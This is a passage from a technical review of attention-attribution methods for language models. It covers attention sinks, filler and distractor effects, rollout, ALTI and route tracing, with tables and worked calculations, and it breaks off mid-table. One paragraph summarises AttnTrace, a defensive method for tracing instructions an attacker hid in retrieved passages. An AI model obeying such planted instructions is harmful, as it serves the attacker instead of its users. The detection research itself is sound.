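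The wording of the template also affects accuracy. When Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% in Llama 33B and from 74.8% to 15.5% in Llama 7B. In most models, accuracy fell further when the strings differed between examples.

They always left the labels visible because of *Label Words Are Anchors*, a 2023 paper by Lean Wang and colleagues. As Bai and colleagues summarise it, the paper proposes that label words act as anchors by collecting information from the examples. Because the labels stayed visible, the ablation can't measure how much they contribute. The idea may also apply less well to arithmetic, because an example's answer is less likely to be useful for the next question. "Sports" could be the answer to the next news question, but the "109" that answers an example about Elizabeth I doesn't help with a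 question about silicon.

Attention to examples can also cause a model to make mistakes. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B how many pans of cupcakes six jars of sprinkles would cover, if each jar was enough for eight cupcakes and each pan held twelve. The model gave the right answer, four, after a worked example about buying a bike. When the example instead described jars that each held 160 quarters, the model multiplied six by 160 and answered ten.

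Yan and colleagues traced this error with a saliency score, which multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the output depends on it. The token "160" had a large effect on the output, even though it had taken in little information from the surrounding problem about quarters in earlier layers. In other cases, tokens that had first taken in more of their context also influenced the output, but they didn't cause errors.

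Such effects are easy to miss in an average. Yan and colleagues ran the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K with 45 different choices of worked example. Overall accuracy stayed within about 4 points, but only 198 problems had the same outcome with all 45. Attention shares measured with one fixed set of examples could vary just as much from question to question.

They then blocked attention from the output to example tokens that attended mostly to themselves. These tokens made up about 16% of the example in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems, rose from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than 1 point, and Llama 3 70B's accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. The blocked tokens were most often symbols such as "=", so the gain may not come mainly from preventing errors like the one with "160".

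Blocking all attention to the examples also reduced the distraction, but the model then failed on problems it had previously solved with every example. So the examples were also helping the model. They may also change filler's effect, which would fit the finding in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that adding examples reverses the ranking of filler types.

### Taking the sinks out of the totals

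The simplest correction gives the likely sinks their own segment and recomputes the other shares without it:

1. Label the first token and the delimiters (turn markers and line breaks) as a separate sink segment. Leave words such as "Answer:" in their own segments.
2. Add up the weights for all segments as usual. This is the raw table.
3. Divide each remaining segment's mass by 1 minus the sink's mass. This is the corrected table.
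4. Report both.

If $M_{\text{sink}}$ is the mass on the sink segment, the corrected mass of any other segment is

$$M_S^{*} = \frac{M_S}{1 - M_{\text{sink}}}.$$

Mutisya and Mugane use the same formula to remove the end marker, language tags and punctuation. The table applies it to made-up shares and leaves out the system prompt to keep the numbers simple.

| | Sink | Examples | Question | Filler |
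|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filler, raw | 60% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| With filler, corrected | – | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Without filler, raw | 75% | 20% | 5% | – |
| Without filler, corrected | – | 80% | 20% | – |

In the raw figures for prompts with filler, the sink dominates and the filler looks minor. After the correction, the filler gets more than a third of the attention that goes to actual text. The correction multiplies the filler's and the question's shares by the same number, so the filler still gets three times as much attention as the question.

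The two conditions show why both tables are necessary. When filler is added, the question keeps its 5% in the raw rows, and all of the filler's weight comes from the sink. In the corrected rows, the question falls from 20% to 12.5%, so the corrected table alone would wrongly suggest that the filler took attention from the question.

The correction also makes differences look larger. Mutisya and Mugane compared how evenly NLLB-200 spread its attention when it was given a reference translation and when it wrote its own. Removing the sinks widened the gap between the two scores from 8.0 to 16.9 points, but it also nearly doubled both scores. The relative difference therefore changed little, with the lower score at 78% of the higher before the correction and 76% after it. Mutisya and Mugane present the larger gap as something the sinks had hidden.

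Whether to correct before or after averaging over heads depends on what is being measured. Suppose one head gives 98% of its weight to the sink and 2% to the filler, while another gives 20% to the sink and 80% to the question. Correcting each head and then averaging gives the filler and the question 50% each, because the first head counts as much as the second despite having only 2% of its weight outside the sink. Averaging first gives the filler 2.4% and the question 97.6%, which better describes where the non-sink weight went. Testing whether a particular head changed how it divides its non-sink weight requires correcting within that head. Heads with more than 90% of their weight on sinks are best listed separately, since dividing by the remaining weight, which is below 0.1, magnifies small differences.

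The delimiters are the hardest part to classify. A line break may be a sink, but it may also hold a summary of the example before it, as the results of Bai and colleagues suggest. Computing the corrected table twice, once with the delimiters in the sink segment and once with them in the examples, shows how much the results depend on this choice. If the two versions differ a lot, it can help to replace the examples with unrelated text of the same length and layout, since any weight that stays on the delimiters is probably sink weight. Weighting each token by the size of its value vector can also discount sinks.

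None of this is possible for DeepSeek V3 from the published totals, because the five segments don't separate the first token from the system prompt. At layer 40, the question received 15.8% of the attention when the prompt had no filler. That would be 23% of the remaining attention if the first token received 30%, or 40% if the first token received 60%, which would be ordinary for a large model.

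Without a separate label for the first token, it is also unclear whether the 5 points that the filler gained with 100 dots came from that token or from the examples. The original measurement included the weights needed to find out, so it would be enough to label the first token separately and add up the rows again.

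## Attention to distractors in right and wrong answers

Unlike a filler dot, a distractor contains information that an attention head can copy. If a prompt contains "Mozart died at 35. Haydn died at 77." followed by a question asking for Mozart's age at death plus 93, a model that copies the wrong age will answer 170 instead of 128. The segments to measure are the evidence (the sentence about Mozart), the distractor (the sentence about Haydn) and the question. Since distractors usually lower accuracy, the obvious test is whether the model attends more to the distractor when it answers wrongly than when it answers correctly.

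### How much accuracy distractors cost

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a benchmark called NoisyBench from eleven existing test sets. These cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, tool use, and "alignment", which here means social bias, self-awareness and survival instinct. Each of the 2,766 questions appears once on its own and once after each of three kinds of distractor:

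- **random documents**, 100 unrelated passages
- **random chat**, 20 unrelated conversations between users and a chatbot
- **hard negatives**, text on the question's topic that does not help to answer it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the hard negatives, and those for the retrieval tests came from the tests themselves. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. The table shows the average scores of seven models from 2025.

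| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

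The paper's headline loss of "up to 80%" comes from the last row and depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. On one tool-use test, the small DeepSeek model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%, which is still large. Every model in the table scored lower with every kind of distractor.

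The losses also vary by task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 84% to 33% on a test that requires combining several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

Some hard negatives may serve as evidence for another answer. One question in the social bias test names two parents who refused to sign a permission slip and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. The distractor was a set of stories about the same people, and the model chose the woman because in one story she accepted her husband's view. Lee and colleagues had filtered out distractors that changed the right answer, but a reader who took these stories as part of the prompt might make the same choice. Such text may therefore explain part of DeepSeek R1's fall from 93.0% to 33.7% on this test, and labelling it "distractor"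 would make the attention figures hard to interpret.

As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer, but longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor while keeping the total length fixed, the mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind did, so length alone doesn't explain the losses.

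Similar text can also help. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put short sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed. The logit is the score the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. "Computers are useful." lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris." raised it by 1.8, probably because the sentence works like a solved example. This is a single query, but it shows why "similar to the question" is too loose a definition of a distractor.

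### Strong attention in wrong answers

Lee and colleagues used simple arithmetic problems from an earlier dataset, rather than NoisyBench, for their attention analysis. In one, the prompt says that the reader has a cat and a dog, then adds a sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. The weights look relevant to the calculation but don't affect the answer. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model trained to reason in writing, and measured its attention to the added text while it produced its answer. The distractor received far more "strong attention" when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

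Neither the text nor the figure's caption defines strong attention or gives the number of problems, the split between right and wrong answers, or the layers and heads included. The direction of the result is clear, but readers can't judge its size or reliability. If the model solved most of these simple problems, the group of wrong answers could be small.

The definition can decide the result. Suppose a distractor has ten tokens, and strong attention means the number of tokens above some threshold:

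| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the ten tokens | 0.04 each | 0.30 on one, 0.005 on the others |
| Attention mass | 0.40 | 0.345 |
| Tokens above 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens above 0.03 | 10 | 1 |

Head A gives the distractor more attention in total, but with a threshold of 0.1, none of that attention counts as strong. Reporting the total attention on each of the distractor, the evidence and the question avoids this dependence on a threshold. It also shows whether any extra attention to the distractor was taken from the evidence.

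### Why similar tokens share the weight

We would expect Head A's pattern when several tokens match a query about equally well. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this dispersion in *AttnTrace*. Their method uses attention to find which passages in a long prompt led to a given output, such as instructions an attacker has hidden there. If the attacker hides two instructions to produce the same output, the model may divide its attention between them, so that each looks less important than it would alone.

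Take $m$ tokens whose keys have $d$ entries, and let $q$ be the query. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest weight on any of these tokens satisfies

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the variance of the keys along the direction in which they differ most. It is zero if the keys are identical. The bound can be derived in three steps:

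1. Leave all other tokens out of the softmax denominator. This can only make $a_{\max}$ larger, so an upper limit for the new value also holds for the old one.
2. Divide the numerator and denominator by the largest exponential. The denominator becomes 1 plus one term for each of the other $m-1$ tokens, and each term is the exponential of minus that token's gap to the highest score.
3. Replace every gap with the largest one that the spread of the keys allows, which is $\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda/d}$.

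When the keys are identical, the gap is 0, so the exponential is 1 and the bound is $1/m$. The last column of the table shows the bound when the largest possible gap is 2.

| Competing tokens | Identical keys | Gap of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

If a prompt gives Mozart's age at death in one sentence and other composers' ages at death in nine more, and a head's query matches all ten ages equally, each age can get at most 10% of the head's attention. Together the ten ages can still take all of it, with up to 90% going to the nine distractors. High total attention to distractors can therefore simply reflect how many there are, as it can for a long row of filler dots.

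The bound is less informative when keys differ. If $\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2\lambda/d}$ stays at 1, the limit is 0.80 for two tokens and 0.72 for ten, but it rises above 0.99 for a hundred, because the largest possible gap grows with $m$. Whether dispersion occurs in a real model therefore has to be measured.

Wang and colleagues measured attention to distractors by inserting false passages into the documents for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. All the false passages supported the same wrong answer, and each replaced a genuine passage, so the prompt stayed the same length. The largest weight on any inserted token, averaged over layers and questions, fell steadily as the number of false passages grew. This is good evidence because the maximum over more tokens would normally rise.

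To correct for dispersion, AttnTrace averages only the highest-weighted tokens of each passage and repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, where similar passages appear together less often. On HotpotQA, it found inserted instructions with a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the best earlier method. Attention can therefore help locate text that influenced an output, at least when an attacker wrote that text to control the output.

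### When retrieved text draws attention from an image

Useful text can also compete for attention. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images using retrieved text. They chose relevant passages, which often contained the answer. With this text added, the models still gave wrong answers to some questions they had answered correctly from the image alone.

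On OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, adding retrieved text reduced attention to the image by 12.1 to 41.1%, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues call this attention distraction. But renormalisation alone would produce the same fall if the text took 12 to 41% of each head's weight. The measurement also covers only the last layer, where the answer position may already have copied what it needed from the image. Retrieval raised accuracy on OK-VQA by 1.9 to 3.8 points in the four main models, so less attention to the image did not mean worse answers overall.

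Zhao and colleagues also observed that attention within the image moved away from the objects the question was about and towards the background. Renormalisation in a single head can't explain this, because it would leave the pattern within the image unchanged. The evidence is a set of attention maps for selected examples and heads, with the image tokens that act as sinks removed. When the sinks were included, the maps looked much the same with and without the text. Zhao and colleagues give no figures on how often the shift occurs or whether it is larger when the answer goes from right to wrong.

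Their correction places the question twice, once after the image and once after the text. In every layer, the second copy then gets a blend of its own attention weights and the weights that the first copy gave to the image, usually half of each. On OK-VQA, they also tested the parts separately:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| Image, text, question | 68.17% | 61.92% |
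| Image, question, text, question | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| The same with blended attention | 70.22% | 64.91% |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounts for 4.2 of the 4.8 points gained, and changing the attention weights adds only 0.6. For Qwen, nearly all of the 1.1-point gain comes from changing the weights. The full method helped LLaVA more on two other datasets, by 9.2 and 6.2 points, but those gains may also come largely from repeating the question.

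The method also corrected LLaVA's answers to about 75% of the OK-VQA questions it had answered correctly without the text but incorrectly with it. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because almost any change to the prompt would turn some of these failures into successes. A fairer baseline would be to repeat the question without blending on the same failures, but Zhao and colleagues report that condition only for the whole dataset.

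### Is the attention responsible for the errors?

The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking suggests that the model went wrong because it attended to the distractor. Harder problems could produce the same pattern if they lead both to more errors and to more searching through the prompt. In the following invented example, attention to the distractor depends only on difficulty:

| | Right | Wrong | Attention to the distractor |
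|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 90 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 hard problems | 30 | 70 | 15% |

Over all 200 problems, the transformer gives the distractor an average of 7.5% of its attention when it answers correctly and 13.8% when it answers incorrectly. But among problems of equal difficulty, attention to the distractor doesn't differ between right and wrong answers.

Running each question with and without the distractor shows whether the distractor causes errors. Lee and colleagues compared accuracy this way on NoisyBench, but they don't report the comparison for the arithmetic problems on which they measured attention. Zhao and colleagues ran both versions and measured attention in each. Their comparison can show that the added text changes both the answers and the attention, but not that either change causes the other.

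To match the difficulty, one could keep only the problems that the model solves without the distractor, then compare attention on those it still solves with the distractor and those it no longer does. It would be better to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare the right ones with the wrong ones, which holds the problem constant. Lee and colleagues generated five answers per question for another analysis, but did not use them to compare attention. Yang, Huang and colleagues provide suitable problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They build school mathematics problems from graphs of the necessary steps, so they can add distractors without changing the solution. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

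A model may also attend to a distractor in order to reject it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If so, some right answers should mention the distractor and reject it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) counted mentions of distractors in models' answers and found far more in wrong answers than in right ones. So when these models mention a distractor, they usually use it. Difficulty could again account for part of the difference. Lee and colleagues did not measure attention separately for mentions that use the distractor and mentions that reject it, which would test more directly whether models attend to distractors in order to reject them.

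Longer reasoning creates another problem because every generated token can attend to the distractor. If 2 in every 100 tokens give it strong attention, a reply of 500 tokens has 10 such tokens and one of 2,000 has 40. Lee and colleagues found that, with hard negatives in the prompt, the longer of a model's five answers were less accurate on every benchmark. Wrong answers were therefore probably longer, which alone would raise a count over the whole reply. Averaging per generated token would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't say whether its measure does so.

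Even a per-token average can miss some of the attention to distractors if it counts only those in the prompt. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) added up each generated token's attention to the image, the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning. With more distracting text, the prompt became longer but received less attention, while the reasoning received more. The models had restated the distractors in their reasoning and kept returning to them there. Labels that cover only the prompt would miss a head's attention to a restated distractor, such as "Haydn died at 77", so the restated sentences need a distractor label too.

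The most direct test is to suppress attention to the distractor and see whether accuracy recovers. Kukreja and colleagues did this in models that answer without written reasoning. They looked for heads that attended to an irrelevant passage before the question and also contributed less to the right answer. Blocking attention to the passage in about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, restored 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks. They had selected the heads on a separate set of factual questions, so the selection alone doesn't explain the recovery.

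These heads copied words from the irrelevant passage, but their support for the right answer fell mainly because they contributed less from the question. Without the passage, they attended to the question and the first token, and part of that attention moved to the passage when it was added. A row of dots can crowd out attention in a similar way, but the passage also supplies words that compete with the answer.

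Blocking attention from the answer position to a distractor doesn't always undo the distractor's effect. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to the passage in all the middle-layer heads, the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the passage recovered 41 to 90% of the loss. In *Back to the Question* (2026), which adds distracting images to questions about a picture, blocking attention from the answer position to those images recovered only 3%. Its results point instead to attention from the prompt's text to the images in the middle layers.

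If earlier layers copy information from a distractor into other text, such as the question, the answer position can then copy it from there. A table of segment totals would count this as attention to the question, so a wrong answer could show very little attention to the distractor that caused it.

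## Value vectors and paths through several layers

An attention weight alone doesn't show what a head copied. A large weight can fall on a short value vector, as happens with attention sinks, so the head copies little from that position. Also, by the middle layers every position holds a mixture of information from earlier positions, so the answer position can pick up a distractor's content from the words of the question. Methods exist to correct both problems, but their results on the filler prompts depend heavily on how they treat attention sinks.

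### A large weight on a short vector

The amount that a head adds to the residual stream from position $i$ is the vector $a_{t,i}\, W_O v_i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the length of this vector instead of the attention weight:

$$\lVert a_{t,i}\, W_O v_i \rVert.$$

In the following invented example, a head attends to two tokens, and vectors have only two entries:

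| | Start marker | "silicon" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Transformed vector $W_O v$ | (0.3, 0.4) | (6, 0) |
| Length of that vector | 0.5 | 6 |
| Weight times length | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Share of the total | 25% | 75% |

By weight, the start marker gets four times as much as "silicon". By the norm-based measure, it gets a third as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages from *What Does BERT Look At?*, which found that heads give much of their attention to separators and punctuation. Those tokens contributed little once vector length was taken into account. For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give them more weight where their vectors were shorter. The correlation was −0.25 for periods and commas and −0.06 for ordinary words. More common words also had shorter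 vectors.

The correction is modest for most tokens. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was about 22% of their mean, but in the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

In DeepSeek V3, the 18% of attention that falls on a hundred dots could therefore move a lot of information or very little. Comparing the lengths of the dots' transformed vectors when the dots come before and after the question would help distinguish these cases. If the vectors are equally short in both places, the dots probably add little to the answer position through the heads being measured. Longer vectors after the question would be consistent with the dots relaying information, although length alone doesn't show what the vectors contain.

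The norm-based measure also ignores direction. If one token contributes (4, 0) and another (−1, 0), their lengths give them shares of 80% and 20%, even though the second token cancels part of the first token's contribution, leaving a sum of (3, 0).

### What a position holds by the middle layers

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how well attention weights reflect the influence of the original tokens. On 1,800 short examples, they used gradients to measure how strongly a head's output responds to a small change in another vector. The correlation between attention weights and each head's sensitivity to its own inputs was above 0.85 in 90% of heads, so the weights are a good guide to which positions a head reads from.

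The correlation between the same weights and each head's sensitivity to the original input tokens fell below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers. In the last four of the 12 layers, the median correlation was below 0.25. By layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, information from different tokens has been mixed many more times, though the causal mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions.

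Pascual and colleagues also found that heads attending to BERT's separators indirectly gathered context from the whole text, because the separators had stored it. This is compatible with the finding that separators contribute little. The study's gradient measure scales the contributions to sum to 1, so it shows where the content came from but not how much there was. A separator can hold information from across the text while a head copies only a small vector from it, and the same could be true of a dot.

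### Attention rollout

Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers into one estimate of how much each original token contributes to a later position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, compute it in four steps:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads of each layer $\ell$, giving a matrix $W_\ell$ with one row for each position that attends.
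2. Mix this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of the residual stream that each position keeps: $A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices in order, from the last layer back to the first: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.
4. Take the row of $R$ for the answer position and add it up by segment.

The multiplication adds up the contributions of all paths through the layers. Suppose the answer position gives 18% of its weight to one dot in layer 2, and that dot gives 8% to the question in layer 1. The mixing step halves these weights to 0.09 and 0.04, so this path contributes their product, 0.0036. Rollout adds this to the contributions of paths that go through other dots or directly to the question.

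Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema propose in the same paper, treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path above carries 0.04 instead of 0.0036. Paths that share a link also share its capacity, so one can't add up what each path could carry alone. An algorithm instead finds the largest total flow between the answer position and each input token. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the prompt length for flow and with the square for rollout. For a 600-token prompt and 61 layers, Abnar and Zuidema's formulas give roughly 22 million steps for rollout and 480 trillion for flow.

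They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and measuring the change in the model's prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

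Neither test used a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens when there is one, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. The bias is large because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the first token takes in nothing from other tokens, while every later position can read from it. As rollout traces weight back through the layers, any weight that reaches the first token therefore stays there. If every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention, 70% of the weight remains on other tokens after one layer, and 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 3%, after ten.

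Rollout makes further assumptions:

- Each position keeps exactly half of its old state in every layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the share coming from other positions was considerably below half in BERT-like models.
- All tokens have equally long value vectors.
- Every head copies the same mixture from a position. A real head may pick out "silicon" from a dot's residual stream and ignore everything else there.
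- The feed-forward parts don't change which content matters.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not as an exact account of how a transformer's internal states change.

### Splitting up a layer's output

Some of these assumptions are avoidable. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduce a method called ALTI. It writes the output $y$ of the attention part, including the old residual stream and the normalisation, as a sum of vectors $T_i$, one per token, plus constants. ALTI then scores each vector by how close it is to the whole output:

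$$c_i = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_i \rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1)}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If two tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0) and (−1, 0), the output is their sum, (3, 0). The first vector is at distance 1 from the output and scores 3 − 1 = 2. The second is at distance 4, so its score would be 3 − 4 = −1, which the formula sets to 0. ALTI therefore assigns 100% to the first token. It then multiplies the matrices of these shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

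Ferrando and colleagues tested the result by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring the average drop in the probability of the model's prediction. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction. The table shows the results for BERT on short film reviews, long film reviews and the singular-or-plural task.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Verb number |
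|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Vector lengths, multiplied across layers | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Including vector lengths improved on plain rollout, and including direction helped more. But ALTI leaves out the feed-forward parts and the final step that turns the last residual stream into a prediction. It ranks tokens the same way whether the question is why a model answered 76 or why it didn't answer 62. It also gives a score of zero to a token that opposes the output, even if removing that token would change the answer.

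*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) accounts for the feed-forward part of a layer with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. The method takes many runs of the model, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

### Tracing the strongest routes

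Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, search for the links that mattered for one prediction instead of scoring all the input tokens. They start from the last residual stream at the answer position and work backwards. At each step they apply ALTI's closeness score to the vectors that make up the current state, including the feed-forward output. They keep the links that score above a chosen threshold, often 0.01 to 0.04, and repeat the search from the positions those links come from.

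For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of the heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching (replacing internal states with those from a different prompt). They also included heads that were active for almost any sentence. Ferrando and Voita report that finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the route-finding method to multilingual models, likewise found that it doesn't need carefully matched prompts but tends to return larger and more generic sets of components.

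On filler prompts, a relay should appear as links from the question to some dots and from those dots to the answer position, but the threshold could hide these links. A hundred dots with 18% of the attention get 0.18% each. If importance roughly followed attention, a threshold of 1% would remove every dot, even though together they received five times as much attention as the question. Adding up the links by segment before applying the threshold would avoid this.

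Ferrando and Voita also observed that the first period in a text usually kept nearly the same residual stream through most layers of Llama 2 7B, with the attention and feed-forward parts adding almost nothing. Later tokens attended to it much as they did to the start marker. A filler dot that behaved this way would act as an attention sink and would pass on no information from the question.

The norm-based measure, rollout, ALTI and the traced routes all take the attention weights as given. If the dots help by drawing weight away from a misleading example, none of these methods will count that effect as part of the dots' contribution.

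### Recent comparisons

Rollout has mostly performed poorly in tests on current language models. *Noiser* (2025) compares methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In one of its tests, rollout's faithfulness score averaged −0.03, about the same as the last layer's raw attention, while four methods based on gradients or on removing inputs averaged 0.48 to 0.59. Rollout's score ranged from −0.36 to 0.46 across the models, so it had some success on one of them.

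*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether open models can stand in for closed ones. It finds that rollout patterns agree closely between models (median $r^2$ of 0.86) but hardly predict the models' attribution scores ($r^2$ of at most 0.02). One possible explanation is that rollout puts so much weight on the earliest tokens in every model that the results look alike regardless of what the models are doing.

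In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare rollout and information flow routes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons in writing about images. They delete or restore input tokens in the order each method ranks them and measure how likely the model's original response remains. The table shows results on MMStar, a visual reasoning test, with image and text tokens ranked together.

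| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Deleting tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| Information flow routes | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 |

Information flow routes did better than rollout mainly when tokens were deleted. FlashTrace, which follows influence back through the written reasoning, did better than both. Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, sums every direct and indirect path between tokens instead of using only the strongest. In one example, the image patch with an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd when all paths were summed. Measuring influence relayed through a hundred weak links would also require summing all the paths.

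VTRACE can't be used unchanged on filler, however. It averages the links over all layers before joining them into paths, so it can count a path whose second step comes in an earlier layer than its first. This matters less with written reasoning, where the model reads each generated word back in at the first layer. The same caution applies to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), where tracing through generated tokens beat direct attribution in all 40 tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average.

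*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) judges methods by whether the components they select can reproduce a model's behaviour when the rest receive values from a different prompt. Information flow routes is one of the methods it considers. The best results came from attribution methods, such as those that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching, and from methods that learn which connections can be cut. When a relay matters, these methods are probably a better next step than a more elaborate rollout.

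### A toy rollout for the filler relay

A crude rollout can show how much the case for a relay depends on its assumptions. Suppose that in every layer, each filler position gives 8% of its attention to the question, 20% to other filler and 72% to the early prompt (the system prompt and examples). The first two figures lie within the ranges that Brauer and colleagues measured in DeepSeek V3, and the third is the remainder. Suppose also that each position keeps half of its state per layer, as in rollout, and that anything copied from a question position counts as question content.

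Let $f$ be the share of a filler position's state that comes from the question. It starts at 0, and the early prompt adds nothing to it because it comes before the question. After each layer, the new share is

$$f_{\text{new}} = 0.5 f + 0.5\,(0.08 + 0.20 f) = 0.6 f + 0.04.$$

The share is 4% after one layer and 6.4% after two. It approaches 10% with more layers, because the formula gives 10% when the input is 10%.

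Suppose the answer position gives 18% of its attention to filler and 3.5% to the question. It gets 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018 units of question content through the filler and 0.035 directly. Filler carries about a third of the total (0.018 / 0.053). By this calculation, most of the question content arrives directly, although the filler receives about five times as much attention.

But much of the 72% may fall on attention sinks. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, measurements of the combined vector that heads copy from sinks show it to be nearly the same for every token that attends to them. Such a vector acts as a constant and carries no news about the prompt. If the whole early prompt is a sink and one drops it, the remaining weights rescale to 8/28 = 29% for the question and 20/28 = 71% for filler:

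$$f_{\text{new}} = 0.5 f + 0.5\,(0.286 + 0.714 f) = 0.857 f + 0.143.$$

This settles at 100%. All 18% of the attention on filler now counts as question content, so filler carries 0.18 / 0.215, or 84%.

| Layers | Question share of a dot, early prompt counted | Question share of a dot, early prompt dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% |
| 5 | 9% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 79% |
| 40 | 10% | 100% |

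The 100% is a result of how the calculation counts sources. With the early prompt gone, the question is the only outside source left, and the dot's original content halves in every layer. If the dots gave the question only 1% of their attention, its share would still settle at 100%, but more slowly.

The disputed assumption that each position keeps half of its state turns out not to affect where the share settles. If $q$ is the dots' attention to the question and $e$ is the attention to the early prompt that counts as content, then the share settles at

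$$f = \frac{q}{q + e}.$$

If each position kept 90% of its state instead of 50%, the first case would still settle at 10%, but it would reach only 5.7% after ten layers. What matters is how much of the early prompt counts as content:

| Of the 72 points on the early prompt, counted as content | Question share of a dot | Carried by filler |
|---|---|---|
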